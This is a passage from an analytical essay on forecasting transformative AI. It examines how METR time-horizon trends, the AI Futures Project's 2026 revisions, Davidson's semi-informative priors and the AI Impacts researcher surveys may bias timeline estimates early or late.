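If METR's trend is steep only because AI is well suited to software, progress on other work should be slower. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on a much wider range of work. The MIT team took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, wrote realistic examples, and gave them to 41 language models. Workers experienced in the job then judged whether a manager would accept the result without edits.

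Frontier models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The length of task they could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That is faster than most of METR's estimates, so software does not appear to be a special case.

But the doubling time on the MIT tasks is misleading, because success there hardly depends on task length. On METR's tasks, GPT-5's two horizons imply that making a task ten times longer cuts the chance of success from 50% to about 13%. On the MIT tasks, the same change cuts it only to about 43%. When the curve is that flat, a small general improvement lets a model achieve the same success rate on much longer tasks. A rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% corresponds to more than five doublings of the horizon. Progress was slower when measured by the failure rate, which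 halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

The flat curve also makes the horizon unstable. For all the MIT models together, the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours. Extended to 80%, it gives a horizon of less than three seconds, which is far outside the range of the tasks and obviously not a useful description of the models' abilities.

Part of the flatness may come from how the study measured task length. Mertens and colleagues asked workers how long each task takes, and errors in those answers would obscure any real effect of length, flattening the curve and making the doubling time look too short. The study also has its own selection problem, because the team used GPT-4 to keep only tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, and tested only work that could be delivered as text.

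The study therefore gives little reason to think that progress is confined to software, but good reason not to apply METR's time horizons to other jobs. Mertens and colleagues extrapolate that by 2030 models will complete 88% to 97% of these tasks at a minimally sufficient standard. They call this an upper bound because computing power may grow more slowly. For output better than an average worker's, the range is 78% to 91%.

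### Saturated tests and untested models

Other features of benchmarks make AI look less capable than it is. A test saturates when the best systems solve nearly all of it, and it then can't measure further progress. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A forecaster who looks only at that score will see progress stop in September, even if AI keeps improving.

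METR (2026) had the same trouble earlier in the year, in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. When a model fails so few tasks, its fitted horizon can be too high as well as too low. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Saturation makes forecasts too late mainly when forecasters mistake the test's ceiling for a slowdown in progress, or leave the newest models out of the trend because nobody can measure them.

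METR may also underestimate what a model can do, because an agent's performance depends on the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts. When METR switched from one such system to another, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose. Scores obtained with imperfect software are a lower limit on what the model could do. But if the software reduces every model's horizon by the same proportion, it lowers the trend without changing the doubling time.

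Testing also takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR skips some models altogether. METR (2026) had formed its view of Claude Mythos 5.2 by September 23 but published it on November 9, a seven-week lag that would make a forecast about seven weeks late. Companies also have stronger models than they have released, but even a model withheld for six months would shift the forecast date by only six months, much less than the uncertainty about the doubling time.

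### Has the trend sped up?

The largest potential late bias comes from fitting a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, to a trend that is getting steeper. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a recent case. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, extended the long-run trend and got a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours for the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace continued. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. The work-week figure reported in November is close to her 80th percentile of 40 hours.

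Some of the acceleration may come from the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed this easier range around 2024, so a trend line that starts then will be too steep and its forecast too early.

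Since early 2025, the horizon has doubled faster than every seven months even beyond the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was already past that stretch, with a horizon of one hour. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, which is 3.6 doublings at 3.3 months each. Even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, gives a doubling time of about five months. Anyone who still uses the long-run rate is therefore probably predicting a work-year horizon too late, though the faster rate may not last until 2029.

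### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has built its forecasts around METR's trend and revised them three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

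They had two main reasons. New measurements persuaded them that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than the 5.5 they had assumed. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. That lower threshold is based on judgment rather than measurement, and it brings the date forward by about six months in the simple arithmetic above.

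By August they wanted to rely less on the horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other inputs, the revenue of AI companies and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

months remaining = D × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

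Kokotajlo put the present uplift u at 2, the uplift U of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time D at five months. That gives 21 months, ending in May 2028.

An uplift of 20 is easier to interpret than a horizon of a year, but the current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated 4, which may well be too high. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Putting 4 into the formula gives September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029.

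All three inputs led to similar dates, which the forecasters took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. The agreement is weak evidence because the estimates aren't fully independent. The inputs set only how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the same model then converts each requirement into a date. The forecasters' own medians still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland. They also assumed that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so regulation or a deliberate slowdown would make the dates too early.

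The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had a median estimate of just before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. That milestone is closer to transformative AI but still concerns AI's capabilities rather than its effects.

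Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given that much acceleration by November less than a 4% chance. Simple extrapolations of several other measures, including how much of its research Anthropic has automated, mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

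The factor of 1.7 is uncertain. METR's central estimate was that progress had doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for the same share of the speedup across that range, its contribution could be a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4. The low end would call for a far smaller revision than 1.7 would.

### How events compare with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes an AI company that automates its programming and then its research during 2027. In April 2026, its authors judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August they raised that to between 70% and 90%. The scenario begins in April 2025, and AI takes over coding about 23 months later. At the August pace, that would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028.

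Individual measures varied widely around the averages. The scenario's coding curve had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, but it was still at 3.1 hours the following May. Company revenue had overtaken the scenario by spring. AI's contribution to research was behind the scenario. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland said this was mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025. Growth since then had been about as fast as they expected, from a lower start.

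In November the forecasters calculated that the same measure was five months *ahead* of the scenario. Either AI's contribution to research grew extraordinarily fast during 2026 or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong. Nobody observes the quantity directly, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The revisions exposed errors in both directions. *AI 2027* was too early, partly because it assumed too much help from AI at the start. The forecasts that followed were too late, because they used too long a doubling time and, if METR's central estimate is right, because their model underestimated how much AI speeds up its own development. The August agreement between horizon, uplift and revenue did not reveal this, since all three relied on the same model of that feedback.

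## Base rates: the semi-informative priors report

Compute estimates and benchmark trends both depend on details of current AI. A base-rate forecast is based instead on how long comparable efforts have taken. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a detailed forecast of this kind, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year the field of AI began. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computation the field uses, and whether anyone has built AGI. The report estimates the probability this person should assign to AGI by 2036.

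Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This definition describes a capability rather than an effect on the economy, so transformative AI might arrive some years after AGI.

### Sixty-four failed years

Davidson starts from a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule assumes that every year of research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and that all values of that chance are equally plausible at the outset. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). By 2020 the field had failed for 64 years, which gives a chance of 1/66 for the following year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

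Davidson considers this far too high. By the same rule, the researchers of 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. His remedy is to set the chance of success in the first year, p, by looking at other ambitious projects. The formulas then become

chance in the next year = 1 ÷ (1/p + n)

chance within m more years = m ÷ (1/p − 1 + n + m)

To get the second, multiply together the chances of failing in each of the m years and subtract the result from 1. Davidson's preferred value for p is 1/300, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is

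16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16) = 16 ÷ 379 ≈ 4.2%

The 64 years without AGI make little difference here, lowering the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. A first-year chance of 1/300 implies a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years, and someone who expected it to take that long would not be surprised if it hadn't arrived after 64.

The start date is debatable too. Davidson also tried 2000, roughly when a computer as powerful as the brain became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols.

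| First-year chance | Counting from 2000 | From 1956 | From 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The first-year chance matters most, and the start date matters only if that chance is fairly high. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.2% with a first-year chance of 1/300, but it treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by how much technology or the economy grew, the estimate rose to about 3%.

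Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method with diagrams. A commenter on the guide's LessWrong copy called the prior useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" for which anyone could give a sensible probability. Davidson partly answers this objection in an appendix, where he shows that one can drop the trials and treat the formula as a guess about the total effort AGI will take. The result still depends largely on that guess.

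### Counting researchers or computation

A calendar year is a crude unit when the field is growing quickly. Davidson's second version counts each 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done. He estimated that this total was growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole. At that pace AI gets through about two and a half times as many trials per year as a typical field, so both n and m in the formula grow by that factor:

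40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

There are more past failures and more future attempts, but with p this low the future attempts affect the estimate more, so it nearly doubles.

The third version counts each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system as a trial. Its central estimate is 15%, because falling prices and rising budgets produce so many trials by 2036. This version is only a partly independent check on Cotra's Biological Anchors, because Davidson took its forecasts of prices and spending, and the figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution, from a draft of that report.

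For the overall forecast, Davidson gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions under which AGI by 2020 had been most likely.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

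Even the high case puts the median date after 2100. The calendar-year formula alone, with p = 1/300, does not reach 50% until 2383.

### Ignoring visible progress

The formula counts every year without AGI as a failure, whether researchers made no progress or came close. By the end of 2026 there had been 70 such years, so the calendar-year chance for the next one had fallen from 1/364 to 1/370. During 2025 and early 2026, the length of software tasks that the best AI could complete 50% of the time rose from one hour to about twelve. Such progress cannot raise the calendar-year estimate. If it is a sign that AGI is getting closer, the method tends to forecast AGI too late, and this bias grows as the evidence accumulates.

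In 2021 Davidson thought the missing evidence made the probabilities for the next few years too high, because the AI systems of the time were plainly far from AGI. He suggested that readers who could rule out AGI before 2026 should count those years as failures in advance, which cut the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. AGI in his sense did not arrive in those years, so the lower figure now applies, unless one also updates the inputs.

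There is a case for ignoring visible progress. Moravec saw computers match the brain's processing power, as he had predicted, but was still badly wrong about the date of human-level AI. Someone who doesn't know what AI still lacks can't tell how much closer any advance has brought it to human level.

Davidson's estimates depend heavily on what is known about the missing breakthroughs. If AGI needs several independent breakthroughs and nobody knows how many remain, the 4.2% rises slightly, to 5.4% if it needs two and 6.9% if it needs a hundred, holding fixed the chance of AGI in the first hundred years. If the number remaining is known, Laplace's rule gives a chance by 2036 of 20% with one left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. Visible progress could therefore justify an earlier date if remaining problems are being solved, or a later one if more are being discovered.

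The argument that this method tends to predict AGI too late has so far been based on how the method works. The method has little short-run record to check, because the formula makes no predictions about intermediate steps. The calendar-year version gave AGI less than a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, so the absence of AGI hardly tests the method. Davidson wanted to try the approach on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left that for future work.

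Davidson forecast too little growth in computation. In his central case, spending on the largest training run rose from $4.6 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2036, while computation became a hundred times cheaper. That implies a 22,000-fold increase in the computation used for the largest run over 16 years. At the 3.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured, the same increase would take about eight years, ending around 2028.

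Correcting this would bring the forecast forward, though not dramatically. Davidson also tested raising the assumed cost of the largest training run in 2036 a thousandfold, from $100 million to $100 billion, and the average chance of AGI across his compute-based versions rose from 11% to 20%.

### Choosing technologies that succeeded

The value of p could push the forecast in the opposite direction. Davidson drew on four groups of comparable cases:

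- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build.** He considered this the most relevant group, and it gave estimates from 1/300 to 1/50.
- **Developments that transformed work and society.** Assuming there have been two in history, he put p below 1/130.
- **Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** Davidson counted ten and expected less than half of one to succeed per decade, so p should be below 1/100.
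- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians resolve about one in 170 of the open ones each year. These are the best data but probably the least like AGI.

For the first group, Davidson's supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists about ten achievements, such as the atom bomb, antibiotics and the journey from the first aeroplanes to the moon landing. They took 78 years on average, which by itself would suggest a p between 1/100 and 1/50. But he picked them because they had succeeded, so the list omits projects that failed or that people abandoned and forgot. This makes any new project look easier than it is and biases forecasts towards early dates.

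Davidson divided p by three to allow for this problem. With calendar years as the trials, that lowers p from 1/100 to 1/300 and the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 4.2%. But three is a guess, since he had no count of the failures. Dividing by ten instead would give p = 1/1000 and a chance of 1.5%. Reviewers suggested adding older and less successful ambitions, such as immortality or turning lead into gold cheaply, which would presumably also lower p.

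Some of the listed successes also measure how long an existing invention took to spread, which is a poor guide to how long a field needs to invent something. The entry for steam, for example, runs from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80% of American power. The entries for solar panels, electrification and the internet have the same problem. It isn't clear which way these entries distort the average.

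For a reader in 2026, the method's bias toward early dates is probably smaller than its bias toward late ones. Even without Davidson's allowance for forgotten failures, the calendar-year version would give less than 9% by 2036. If the count starts in 1956, that version cannot give more than 20% by 2036 for any choice of p, however strong the evidence from AI itself.

### How Epoch AI rated the models

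Epoch AI compared Davidson's report with four other models in a literature review. It distinguished inside-view models, which use details such as the growth of computation, from outside-view models, which rely on broad historical patterns. Eight Epoch staff members then assigned the five models weights totaling 100%, based on how likely they thought each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right.

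| Model | View | Median date | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors | Inside | 2052 | 50% |
| Semi-informative priors | Outside | After 2100 | 28% |
| Past shifts to faster economic growth | Outside | After 2100 | 16% |
| Rate of major AI insights | Outside | After 3000 | 3% |
| Emulating a human brain on a computer | Inside | 2064 | 3% |

All three outside-view models gave later dates than both inside-view ones. Epoch AI attributes the gap largely to the long tails of the outside-view models, which give a lot of probability to dates centuries away. Those dates probably correspond to futures where AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has yet foreseen. The inside-view models extend trends that researchers already understand, and give less weight to such surprises. The gap therefore partly reflects how much each approach allows for unknown obstacles, and the difference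 in median dates alone can't show which approach is right.

The staff also disagreed, giving Davidson's report weights from 8% to 50%. Two of the eight trusted it more than Biological Anchors. Epoch AI's weighted average of all five models had a median of 2089.

Including the outside-view models in that average biases the result toward later dates. Biological Anchors already uses evidence about computation and algorithms that most of Davidson's method deliberately omits. Averaging the two treats them as rival forecasts, although Davidson meant forecasters to revise his estimate using that evidence. Epoch AI itself describes explicit models as roughly "prior-forming", meaning that they give forecasters a starting point for their final judgment.

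### A starting point to be updated

Davidson said that someone who arrives at 5% should next ask whether the remaining evidence points higher or lower. He named expert surveys and Cotra's report as reasons to go higher, and the long record of steady American economic growth as a possible reason to go lower.

In 2021 the method also served as a reply to people who thought decades of failure made AGI very unlikely soon. In Davidson's framework, failure alone can't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone with a figure that low must either be relying on other evidence or have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

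A probability of 4.6% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 21. To raise it to 50% by 2036, other evidence would have to be about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. AI that can finish tasks lasting many hours would be surprising if AGI were still three centuries away, so it is strong evidence against the very late dates that make up most of Davidson's distribution. It is much weaker evidence for 2036 over 2056, because we could easily see such AI in either case.

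## Surveys of AI researchers: the AI Impacts series

Davidson gave expert surveys as one reason to assign a higher probability than a base-rate estimate. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, which has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences for dates four times since 2016. These researchers can take account of the visible progress that Davidson's formula leaves out. But they don't show their reasoning, so critics can't trace an error to a wrong growth rate, as they did with Cotra's report. Any argument that the surveys are biased has to rest on who answers, how much the wording changes their answers, and how their earlier predictions turned out.

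### The four surveys

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts sent surveys to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues widened the sample to six venues for the October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Survey | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Median date, high-level machine intelligence | Median date, full automation of labor |
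|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

A fourth survey, in December 2024, drew 1,580 responses. AI Impacts released the results in 2026 under a headline describing advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. For both, it tells respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work where being human is inherently an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

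Neither event is transformative AI, because AI could change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did while people still do some jobs better. A reader who treats either date as the date of transformative AI will therefore tend to expect it too late. The instruction to ignore adoption tends to make that reader expect it too early, because a technology that few people use hasn't yet changed the economy. Which error is larger depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI, and the survey answers don't settle that.

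The median date for HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Forecasters who use their evidence well should revise their dates later about as often as earlier, so a long run of revisions toward earlier dates would suggest that the first dates were too late. But there have been only two revisions, one of them small, and the date for FAOL moved 26 years later before it moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey also sampled from a different set of venues, which may account for some of that year's shift.

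### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts asks each respondent for only three points on a curve of probability over time. Some respondents get the "fixed-probabilities" version and name the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others get the "fixed-years" version and give the probability that HLMI will exist within set periods, such as 10 or 20 years.

The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. This gives a function Fᵢ(t), the chance that person i assigns to HLMI by year t. They then average the curves of all N respondents:

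F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) ÷ N

The median date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, F(t) for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

This kind of average mixes each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. If one respondent in ten were certain of HLMI by 2027 and the other nine were certain it would take much longer, the average would be 10% in 2027, even though no respondent gave that answer. So the early part of the curve may mostly reflect the views of a confident minority. The 2047 median depends on more respondents, but it also combines people who expect HLMI within a few years with people who don't expect it in their lifetimes.

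### Tasks, occupations and fixed years

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to the question about tasks or the one about occupations, so the two groups should hold similar views on average. But in 2023 their median dates were 69 years apart.

The gap is odd because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues found the result surprising and could not explain it, though the gap had exceeded sixty years in the two earlier surveys as well.

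The questions differ in more than their definitions. Respondents in the FAOL group answer questions about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before they give a date for FAOL. Thinking about specific jobs may remind them of difficulties they would miss if asked only about "every task". Only the HLMI group is told to assume that science continues without major disruption, which should make its dates earlier. But this assumption could explain the 69-year gap only if researchers otherwise expected an extraordinary amount of disruption.

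Some respondents may also think about adoption despite the instruction not to, because the word "occupation" suggests employers, customers and licensing rules, which all slow adoption. If they do, the FAOL dates are too late for the event AI Impacts defined, but they include part of the delay that matters for transformative AI.

The fixed-years version produces later dates than the fixed-probabilities version. For example, someone who gives 2045 as the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving might say 30% when asked for the chance by 2045. One possible reason is that people who must name a year for a 90% chance have to accept that HLMI will almost certainly arrive eventually. The fixed-years version doesn't require this, but it lets people express general doubt by giving a low probability for every period. It is hard to say which version distorts people's actual beliefs. AI Impacts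 averages both versions, so the published median lies between the dates that each would give alone.

Wording seems to affect researchers' answers about risk much less than their answers about dates. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents in 2023 answered questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction in four different forms. The median probability was 5% for three of the forms and 10% for the other.

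### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Most reports of the surveys mention only the HLMI date. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations, reasoning that both groups had described the automation of roughly the same work. More people had answered the question about tasks, so Adamczewski resampled the answers about occupations to give both sets equal weight. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and 50% by 2073.

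Adamczewski also replaced the mean of respondents' probabilities for each year with the median. This has a large effect on the numbers, but Adamczewski has very low confidence that it is an improvement, compared with moderate confidence in combining the two questions. A third change, to more flexible curves, makes almost no difference.

The date of 2073 is 26 years later than the usual headline of 2047, so quoting 2047 as "what AI researchers expect" makes them sound more bullish than their answers as a whole suggest. This biases reports of their opinion toward early dates, whether or not the opinion is right. If researchers underestimate the pace of AI, quoting the earlier date could still bring the published figure closer to the truth.

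### Who answers

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. Those who find the idea of human-level AI absurd may be less willing to answer a questionnaire about it. Sarma and colleagues also warn that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Either bias would make the forecast dates too early.

The possible size of this bias follows from a standard formula, in which r is the response rate:

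bias = (1 − r) × (average answer of respondents − average answer of non-respondents)

If respondents gave HLMI by 2047 a 50% chance on average and nonrespondents would have given it 40%, then with a response rate r of 0.15, the survey overstates the whole field's estimate by 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 percentage points. The 2023 curve rises from 10% to 50% over twenty years, about two points a year, so correcting for this would move the median a little over four years later, or more if the curve flattens after 2047. A gap of 25 points between the two groups would move it about eleven years later.

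Grace and colleagues tried to limit the problem by paying participants, which attracts some people who have no interest in the topic, and by giving few hints about the survey's content beforehand. They also found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates.

This check is useful but indirect. It would detect a survey that had missed, for example, most senior researchers or most researchers in one region. It can't detect whether people who responded because the subject appealed to them hold different opinions from non-respondents of the same age, seniority and country. Participation therefore probably still biases the forecasts toward early dates, but the two groups' opinions would have to differ implausibly to move the date as much as the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" does.

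### What researchers know and what they might gain

Researchers who publish at AI conferences understand part of the technology, but that doesn't mean they can predict dates. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting in general. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. Both groups had published at the same conferences, so technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the 44-year difference.

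Lack of forecasting skill mainly adds random error. Bias requires something that pushes most researchers in the same direction. Specialization might do this by making their dates too late, since researchers know the obstacles in their own area well but may hear of advances elsewhere only after a delay. But researchers who spend years raising scores on a benchmark may come to think it captures most of the real problem, and would then give dates that are too early.

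It is also hard to tell which way researchers' motives bias their forecasts. Excitement about AI brings them grants, jobs and investment, which could make their dates earlier. But they also remember their field's broken promises, and may give later dates to protect their reputations. Both pressures should be weaker in these surveys than in public, because AI Impacts publishes the answers without names.

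None of these arguments settles the direction of the error by itself, but they imply different short-run results. If enthusiasm dominates, AI should tend to reach nearer milestones later than researchers predicted, and if caution or a narrow view of the field dominates, it should tend to reach them earlier.

### Milestones from 2016 and 2023

AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks, 39 of them in 2023. Several of the dates forecast in the 2016 survey have now passed or nearly passed, and a few of the tasks are defined clearly enough to judge.

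| Task in the 2016 survey | Median date | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | An AI beat leading professionals in 2019 | Roughly right |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | No robot could do this by then | Too early |
| Write simple algorithms in clean Python code | About 2024 | Language models could do this by about 2021 | Too late |
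| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT could do this around the end of 2022 | Too late |

These four tasks don't show a strong bias either way, and they are too few to judge the whole list by. Two of the forecasts were too late, by three or four years on predictions made eight or ten years ahead, and both involved language or code. The one that was too early involved a physical skill.

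The near-term predictions from 2023 look, if anything, slightly too late. Researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance by 2028 of building a payment-processing website from scratch and of downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. AI agents can now finish software tasks that take a person about a work week, so both are probably feasible already.

Adding up the milestones AI has reached so far overstates how often forecasts with distant dates are too late, even if researchers err equally in both directions. Suppose researchers predict that AI will do a task in 2050. If AI does it in 2026, the forecast is immediately known to be too late, but if AI doesn't do it until 2080, the forecast can't be counted as too early until 2050. Tasks whose predicted dates have already passed, such as folding laundry, allow a fairer comparison.

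Track records from other groups of experts suggest that, over a short period, their forecasts tended to give dates that were too late. In Todd's scoring, AI experts predicted slower progress than actually occurred, though they underestimated it less than superforecasters did.

### The mathematics miss

Researchers were most wrong about mathematics. In 2016 they didn't expect AI to match the best students in the Putnam, an American university competition, until around 2050. In 2023, VentureBeat reported, they estimated that AI would be able to prove theorems worthy of today's top mathematics journals in 22 years (2045). They expected it to take 27 years (2050) to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for solving a famous open problem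 was about 2054, according to Todd. If AI Impacts calculated the two figures in the same way, the expected date had moved later.

AI reached this milestone within two years. An OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026, and in July AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the Jacobian result by the next morning. Todd lists an apparent AI solution to one Millennium Prize problem in September and solutions to hundreds of other important open problems by October.

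If the Jacobian conjecture counts as a famous open problem, the 2054 date was about 28 years too late. The conjecture isn't one of the Millennium Prize problems, but the survey gave those only as examples of long-standing unsolved problems.

How much this reveals about researchers' bias depends on the probability they gave to such an early date, which a median doesn't show. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. If researchers had given each of 39 tasks a 7% chance of arriving that early, and all their estimates were sound, two or three of the tasks would have done so anyway:

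39 × 0.07 ≈ 2.7

A single very large miss is therefore compatible with unbiased forecasts. The misses on competition problems, publishable theorems and famous conjectures probably all happened because AI turned out to be much better at mathematics than nearly anyone expected, so together they aren't much stronger evidence of bias than one miss would be.

Mathematics may also be unusual because a computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics especially well suited to reinforcement learning, as METR's software tasks are. Researchers who underestimated progress in mathematics by decades may have forecast progress in nursing or plumbing much more accurately.

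### From milestones to HLMI

HLMI requires every task, so its date is set by the last task that machines master. If Tᵢ is the date for task i, then

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

An error on one task changes the date of HLMI only if that task would have been the last. A forecaster could be 28 years too late on mathematics and still exactly right about HLMI if another task, such as surgery or house repairs, takes until 2047.

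In 2023, however, researchers did place famous mathematics problems among the last things AI would do. Their median date for AI to solve them was 2050, three years after their median for HLMI, even though HLMI can by definition do every task, including this one. Different respondents answered the two questions, and medians needn't be perfectly consistent, but the reversal suggests that people who gave dates for HLMI had not gone through a list of hard tasks and picked the slowest. They more likely gave a general impression of how fast AI was improving.

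If so, the error in the mathematics forecast is also relevant to the HLMI date. The surveyed researchers' general impression of the pace of progress led them to expect AI to solve famous conjectures only in the 2050s. That impression was too slow, at least for intellectual work, and it presumably shaped their HLMI date of 2047 as well. They also gave that date before most of the acceleration that METR has measured since 2024. Both points make a late bias more likely than an early one for any milestone that consists mainly of thinking, writing or programming.

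The case is weaker for HLMI as AI Impacts defines it. The 2016 survey's clearest example of a forecast that was too early was a robot folding clothes, and HLMI requires machines to do every physical task at lower cost than human workers. Slow progress in robotics could delay HLMI until 2047 or later, even if AI outperforms people at all desk work long before then. Interested people were also probably overrepresented among the respondents, which makes the date somewhat too early, perhaps by several years.

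The FAOL date of 2116 is easier to judge, and it looks too late. It would be right only if machines took ninety years from 2026 to learn the remaining occupations, with physical work staying unautomated for most of that time. The people who gave this date also belonged to the same population that expected a famous mathematical proof to take about thirty years. Adamczewski's date of 2073 has part of the same late bias, because half its weight comes from the same answers.

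The surveys' dates are therefore probably too late for transformative AI, though this is less certain for 2047 than for 2073 and 2116. Transformative AI doesn't require machines to do everything, so slow progress in robotics would delay it less than it would delay HLMI. 2047 could be too early mainly if, once AI can do most intellectual work, the economy takes a long time to change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. AI's success in mathematics is no evidence about how long that will take.

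## Forecasting panels: superforecasters, experts and volunteers

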